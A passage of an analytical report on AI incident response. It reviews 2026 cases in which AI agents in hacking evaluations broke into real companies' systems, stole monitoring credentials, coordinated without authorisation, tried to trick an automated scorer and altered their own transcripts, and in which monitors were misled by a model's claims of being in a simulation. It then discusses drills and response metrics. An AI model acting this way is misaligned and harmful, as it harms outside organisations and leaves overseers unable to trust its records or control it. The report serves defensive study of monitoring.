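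Finding a known incident is much easier than finding an unknown one, and OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight has improved its ability to find this type of behaviour. Its report also doesn't give the monitor's false-alert rate. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so even a low rate of false alerts could bury the real ones.

The test also assumes that staff would have acted on the page. The on-call team received a genuine alert on 27 June, investigated it correctly and let the run continue.

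Anthropic ran a similar test on break-ins by its own models. Its new monitors, which read chains of thought after a run, would have missed the case that worried it most but caught the others. In the missed case, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in its tests. A company should therefore not rely only on a monitor that judges an action by the model's own account of it.

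### Thirty minutes to decide

Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had concluded that it was dangerous enough to stop. Under the new rule, a run with a severe alert stops unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong. If the rule had covered the alert of 19 July and staff had used the full time allowed for both steps, they would have paused the activity by 13:03, more than four and a half hours before they began stopping it and 100 minutes before the recorded theft of the 956 secrets.

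The alert of 27 June was accurate, but a responder who thinks that hacking is normal in a hacking test might still dismiss it as a false alarm. OpenAI is developing severity levels that should reduce this risk. The behaviours that would trigger escalation include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. The message board would have counted as unauthorised coordination even if nobody had yet established that any agent could reach the internet.

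OpenAI also plans to define who has the authority to make important decisions during such an incident, including pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart. Its report doesn't assign these decisions to particular people or roles. Assigning them would have mattered in early July, when somebody approved the return to testing without the full history of the message board.

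Some of the controls are also unfinished. OpenAI is building a tool to find and halt every run of an evaluation or type of agent, and is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond. Automatic shutdown is a sensible default for tests, since stopping one harms nobody outside the company. But the theft of the monitoring tool's credentials on 19 July shows that OpenAI can't assume agents won't gain access to such a control.

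### How Anthropic found its own cases

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on Thursday 23 July. That day, Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations as soon as it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on Monday and published its account on Thursday 30 July.

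Anthropic's decision to stop before confirming the problem compares well with OpenAI's decision on 27 June, but the rest of its record is less impressive. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also waited three days, including a weekend, to notify the victims, although in one case Claude had obtained credentials and several hundred rows of production data. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity themselves.

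The first search also missed an incident because the AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set from evaluations that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this filter selected. The new search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It was far more thorough than the first, but its second stage still relied on Claude's judgement.

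Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told during the evaluation that they had no internet access and they reasoned as if real systems were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that interpretation. Researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 case from several points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but kept taking offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

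OpenAI released information more gradually. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and it did not mention the alert of 27 June. In updates on 28 July, it added that the models had used accounts on four other services during the incident. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted these updates with Hugging Face's much fuller account. OpenAI's technical report came 36 days after the first statement. There is a trade-off between speed and accuracy, as Anthropic's withdrawn explanation shows, but OpenAI could have disclosed the date of the first alert without knowing why the models had behaved as they did.

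### What the outside review can establish

METR and Redwood's reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. From this they concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main period, which is good coverage for such a large incident.

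The review also found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing impossible tasks, than in getting the test's solutions. OpenAI had written in July that the agents were after the solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not remove an incentive to attack the scorer.

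The reviewers found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed one command when the agent had run another. All the examples they found were small tests that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A chain of hashes would not have exposed these changes, because the entries were already false when the software recorded them. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the reviewers received.

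Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers could read only a small part of the material themselves. They gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that took the reviewers some time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made its conduct seem more innocent than it was. The reviewers saw no clear case of lying but weren't confident that they would have detected one. Hugging Face's rapid analysis of its logs used a different model but calls for similar caution.

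OpenAI set the limits of the review and could remove non-public information from the published text. The reviewers report that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models. Anthropic has agreed to a broader investigation of its own incidents. METR will have at least eight weeks for it and access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred.

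The reviewers' remit excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies, which is the main limitation for judging incident response. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, so their work neither confirms nor challenges OpenAI's three-sentence account of 27 June. To properly assess the decision to let the run continue that day, an evaluator would need the responders' notes, the information they had about the earlier activity in May, and the reason they gave for the decision.

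## Testing and scoring response capability

An organisation can test how well it would respond to an incident by staging one and measuring what happens. It then doesn't have to wait for a real incident and reconstruct its staff's decisions from incomplete notes. Nimura, who considers observability and controllability measurable, recommends such tests, but neither his slides nor the AI Safety Institute's approach book explains how to run or score them.

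### Recreating real incidents

Nimura argues that tests before deployment can't fully describe an AI system, because its behaviour in use also depends on real users, data and tools. Rerunning the same tests in the operating environment would help, but he considers that insufficient and also wants "incident-based evaluation", which recreates incidents from what actually happened.

Suppose Company I wants to know whether it has fixed the weakness behind its call centre chatbot's false promises of free returns. In an ordinary test, the company would ask the chatbot about returns and check its answers. In an incident-based test, it would plant a new false instruction in the FAQ database, as the attacker did, and see whether its monitoring flags the edit, whether staff find the entry, and whether they can remove it without shutting down the chatbot.

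Nimura distinguishes system readiness from organisational readiness. A system is ready if it is prepared in practice to detect, analyse, contain and recover from incidents. He considers organisational readiness equally important but does not define it. The approach book defines a good response posture as one in which the organisation can assess a situation, make judgements, respond and later explain its reasons, and people do most of that work.

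A company could find out what slows its response by staging the same fault three times with different people. Suppose an engineer who knows where the fault is contains it in 4 minutes, which is about as fast as the controls allow. An expert who has all the records but doesn't know the fault takes 25 minutes, and the ordinary night shift takes 90. The expert therefore needs about 21 minutes to find the fault. The night shift's additional 65 minutes probably come from staffing, training, procedures or waiting for permission, and better logging software may do little to reduce them.

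### Candidate measures

Security teams already measure how long incident response takes. The 2012 incident handling guide by Cichonski and colleagues suggests recording how long a team takes to discover an incident and to reach each later stage, such as containment. The other measures in this table are illustrations, not accepted standards.

| Measure | Calculation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recording coverage | Actions in the trace ÷ all actions the system took | Illustrative |
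| Time to detect | First harmful action to the decision to respond | Established |
| Time to locate the cause | Decision to respond to identifying the faulty part | Adapted from established stage times |
| Time to contain | Decision to respond to the end of harmful actions | Established |
| Containment precision | Faulty parts stopped ÷ all parts stopped | Illustrative; borrowed from information retrieval |
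| Containment recall | Faulty parts stopped ÷ all faulty parts | Illustrative; borrowed from information retrieval |

Recording coverage is hard to calculate because any count based on the trace leaves out actions missing from it. The problem may be common, since James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged" in an abstract for NIST's May 2026 workshop.

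A company can estimate how complete an agent's trace is by comparing it with a second record. Suppose the trace lists 460 tool calls, the network's log lists 450, and 414 calls appear in both. The trace then contains 92% of the calls in the log (414 of 450). If the two records miss calls independently, the trace also contains about 92% of all calls, and the agent made about 500. If both records miss the same connection, the true coverage is lower. The missing 8% could include every call that ships goods, so the company should calculate coverage separately for actions that move goods, spend money or delete data.

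Time measures depend on when timing starts and stops. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes that AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. This threshold is clear, but a company that took three months to notice an incident and 23 hours to report it would comply. Measuring detection time only up to the first alert is also too generous, since OpenAI's first alert in 2026 came 22 days before staff began stopping the evaluation responsible.

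A team's average time to detect can hide its worst failures, because faults it never notices have no detection time. If a team detects seven of ten planted faults after 20 minutes each and misses the other three, its average is still 20 minutes. The team should therefore report the share of faults it found next to the average.

Precision and recall measure how accurately responders contained the fault. Suppose an AI system has 12 parts, 3 of them faulty, and responders stop 4 parts, of which 2 are faulty:

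precision = 2 / 4 = 50%

recall = 2 / 3 ≈ 67%

The responders stopped four of the 12 parts. Two of those four were healthy, and one of the three faulty parts is still running. Their precision, the share of stopped parts that were faulty, was therefore 50%, and their recall, the share of faulty parts that they stopped, was 67%. Stopping all 12 parts would have raised recall to 100% and lowered precision to 25%.

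Which response is better depends on the costs. Suppose responders stop two healthy parts of a system and leave one faulty part running, when stopping everything would have stopped nine healthy parts. If stopping a healthy part costs $5,000 and leaving the faulty one running costs $10,000, their choice costs $20,000, compared with $45,000 for stopping everything. If leaving the faulty part running costs $200,000, their choice costs $210,000 and they should have stopped everything. An average of precision and recall would be the same in both cases, so it is better to report the two separately, along with the costs.

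The percentages also depend on how the company counts parts. If it relabelled one of the stopped faulty parts, say a memory store, as five stores, precision would rise to 75% and recall to 86% without any change in the response. The company should fix its list of parts before the test and base it on what staff can stop separately.

### Running a drill

After a real incident, nobody may be certain which parts were faulty. In a drill the organiser knows, because she planted the fault.

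The person who sets up the drill should not be one of the responders. For Company I, she might add an FAQ entry telling the chatbot to offer free gift wrapping to anyone who mentions a "blue card", which doesn't exist. Before the drill, she writes down which parts are faulty, what would force her to end the drill early, and how she will remove the entry. She gives a copy to a manager who can stop the drill and tells nobody on the response team.

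The organiser also has to decide where to run the exercise. Running it on the live system tests the real alarms and night shift, but customers might receive the false offer. Using a copy of the system protects customers, but its alerts may not reach the on-call phone. One compromise is to plant the false offer in the live database and let only test accounts retrieve it. If the agent ships goods, the organiser should connect its shipping tool to a simulated warehouse.

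An invented drill might go as follows.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | Organiser plants the entry | None yet |
| 01:20 | Chatbot makes the false offer to a test account | Detection clock starts |
| 01:50 | Monitor raises an alert | None yet |
| 02:05 | Analyst decides that the alert is real | Time to detect: 45 minutes |
| 02:15 | She disconnects the whole FAQ database | Time to contain: 10 minutes |
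| 03:05 | She finds the planted entry | Time to locate the cause: 60 minutes |
| 03:20 | She reconnects the database without that entry | Interruption: 65 minutes |

If the database has 300 entries and staff can disconnect each one separately, her recall was 100% and her precision about 0.3%. That might be acceptable at 2 a.m., when few customers are asking questions, but much less so on a busy afternoon. Afterwards, she explains her decisions and the organiser compares her explanation with the records, which tests the last part of the institute's definition of posture. The organiser also checks that no copy of the planted instruction remains.

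The company then has to repeat the exercise with different faults, times and staff. If a team contains the fault within its time limit in eight drills out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%, so an improvement from six successes to eight could easily be luck.

Responders who expect a drill may watch their screens more closely than usual or dismiss a real alert as another test. Some scheduled drills should therefore contain no fault, so that the organiser can count false alarms. Staff should treat every alert as real until the organiser tells them otherwise.

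### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary incident without touching the system. In-Q-Tel's version, as Brennen describes it, is a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In one scenario, a data scientist finds bias in a deepfake detector while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Brennen reports no results from these sessions.

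An exercise like this is cheap and can't harm customers. It can show that two managers each think the other has the authority to stop the system, or that nobody knows whom to call at the supplier. It is well suited to testing several of the nine topics Brennen wants a response policy to cover, including who makes decisions, who is accountable and how to communicate during an incident.

A tabletop exercise is much less useful for the technical topics on her list, such as how to reproduce an incident and keep custody of affected data. The facilitator may announce that the logs point to a particular document, when in practice the search might take six hours or the log might not exist. A participant who says "we would revoke the agent's access" hasn't shown that the revocation works, or that the agent has no second account. The exercise therefore gives no evidence about recording coverage, precision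 or recall, and its times mostly reflect how long people talked. A sensible order is to settle responsibilities in a tabletop exercise and then run a drill to test the controls.

### Three published assessments

Three publications from 2026 assess responses on a larger scale, though none measures how quickly or accurately a team contains a fault.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified what organisations, courts and others reportedly did after AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three public incident collections and used a language model to extract the actions taken after each incident. They classified the actions from 6,893 entries. They started with an MIT taxonomy built from 831 measures in 13 existing frameworks and added categories for restrictions on a system, legal and regulatory action,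 financial and market responses, and avoidance or denial.

The nine added subcategories accounted for 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the collection. A company that prepared only for the measures in the original taxonomy would therefore be unprepared for much of what follows an incident that reaches the press. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Company I's drill could include a customer who demands the free gift wrapping.

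The data can't be used to rank responses by quality. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that a reported action may be only an announced commitment, and they didn't check whether the action was taken or helped. News articles also cover lawsuits and public statements more than repairs made inside a company. The extraction introduced some errors too, and a second language model judged 86.7% of 375 sampled statements faithful to the article.

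More reports from companies would fill part of this gap. The AI Incident Database's *Introducing AI Incident Responses* describes a form that organisations involved in an incident can use to submit their own account. The database plans to praise companies that respond for their good governance, which may encourage submissions but also gives companies a reason to make their accounts flattering.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask what governments would need to be able to do in a crisis. They drew up scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar cases, they looked for scenarios in each class covering all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the outcome.

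In one scoring method, a capability is a function applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, a rater decides whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects, each on a three-point scale.

The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team itself supplied at most two ratings for each, so the numbers are only illustrative. The team judged that governments would generally have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highly under most of the decision rules the team tried. But under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed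 models in 32%.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. This is a good argument against scoring readiness as an average. A government with 11 of the 12 would score 92%, but its response would fail. Even with all 12, if each worked 95% of the time independently, they would all work at once only about 54% of the time. An average would also overrate a company that has excellent logs and a precise off switch but nobody available to use them.

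Mengesha and colleagues map the capabilities a crisis would demand. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) comes closer to measuring what governments have. The report, written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sorts public evidence about 24 countries into five tiers (S, A, B, C and D) on each of 22 indicators. It doesn't give any country an overall score or ranking.

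One indicator covers incident response, emergency coordination, recovery and later improvement. The requirements for its tiers are roughly these:

| Tier | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| S | An emergency plan that covers AI, a real AI incident handled since 2024, a review or improvements afterwards, and either coordination between agencies or a record of recovery |
| A | A plan, an exercise or real incident, and at least one of coordination, review or recovery |
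| B | A plan, plus coordination, an exercise or a real incident |
| C | A plan, an exercise or a real incident |
| D | None of these |

About 40% of the countries scored S or A, meaning they have what Qiao and colleagues call "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds did so for monitoring risks, but fewer than 30% did for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders.

The tiers record whether a country has responded but not how well it did so. A country that took six months to contain an incident and then published a review could reach the top tier, while one that had prevented every incident could not. Qiao and colleagues also treat missing public evidence as a "no", so a secretive government may look less prepared than it is.

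### Problems with scoring

Most organisations have had few serious AI incidents, so they have little to recreate in tests. Two incidents a year are too few to calculate a reliable average. Near misses and other companies' incidents would provide more material, but only if somebody reports them in enough detail to reproduce. Qiao and colleagues found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in only about a quarter of the countries they studied.

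Drills based on past incidents can also leave a team unprepared for different ones. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations didn't anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. In the US, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

A company could vary three features of its drills: whether there is an attacker, whether the fault is inside the company or at a supplier, and whether the harm is sudden or gradual. That gives eight kinds of drill, several of which may be new to the company. It should also score new and repeated faults separately, because a team that contains 90% of repeated faults but only 40% of new ones has mostly learned to handle the specific faults it practiced.

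Scores can also reward paperwork. The approach book's only checklist has five yes-or-no questions for a chief AI officer, such as whether the officer recognises the need to monitor and control AI and has envisioned a response posture. The AI Safety Institute intends it as a guide to which chapters to read, but an organisation could answer yes to every question without ever having stopped an AI system. Qiao and colleagues guard against this more carefully by not counting a rule as implemented just because it has been adopted. But a country can still reach tier B with an emergency plan and a coordination arrangement that may both exist only on paper.

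Teams can game performance measures. A team can shorten its time to contain by shutting everything down at each alert, or its time to detect by treating every anomaly as an incident. Reporting precision and false alarms alongside the times exposes these tactics. Somebody outside the team should also choose the faults used in tests, because a manager whose bonus depends on the score has a reason to choose easy ones.

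The hardest objection to answer is that small firms often rent their AI systems and can't see or stop much of what happens inside them. Nimura accepts that no single organisation can evaluate some critical factors. A 20-person firm could score badly on recording coverage because its supplier keeps the logs, and the firm couldn't quickly change that.

Money is also a limit. The institute cites a Forrester estimate that incident response takes 10% to 15% of cybersecurity budgets. At that rate, a firm that spends $40,000 a year on security would have $4,000 to $6,000 for all its incident response, including drills.

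A firm that rents a chatbot from a supplier can still test the parts of the response it controls. It can time how long staff take to disconnect the chatbot and answer customers themselves. It can also call the supplier at night, ask for the log of one test conversation and record how long the log takes to arrive. A supplier with hundreds of similar customers could run the more expensive drills once and share the results with all of them, though those customers would want someone independent to choose which faults the drills test.
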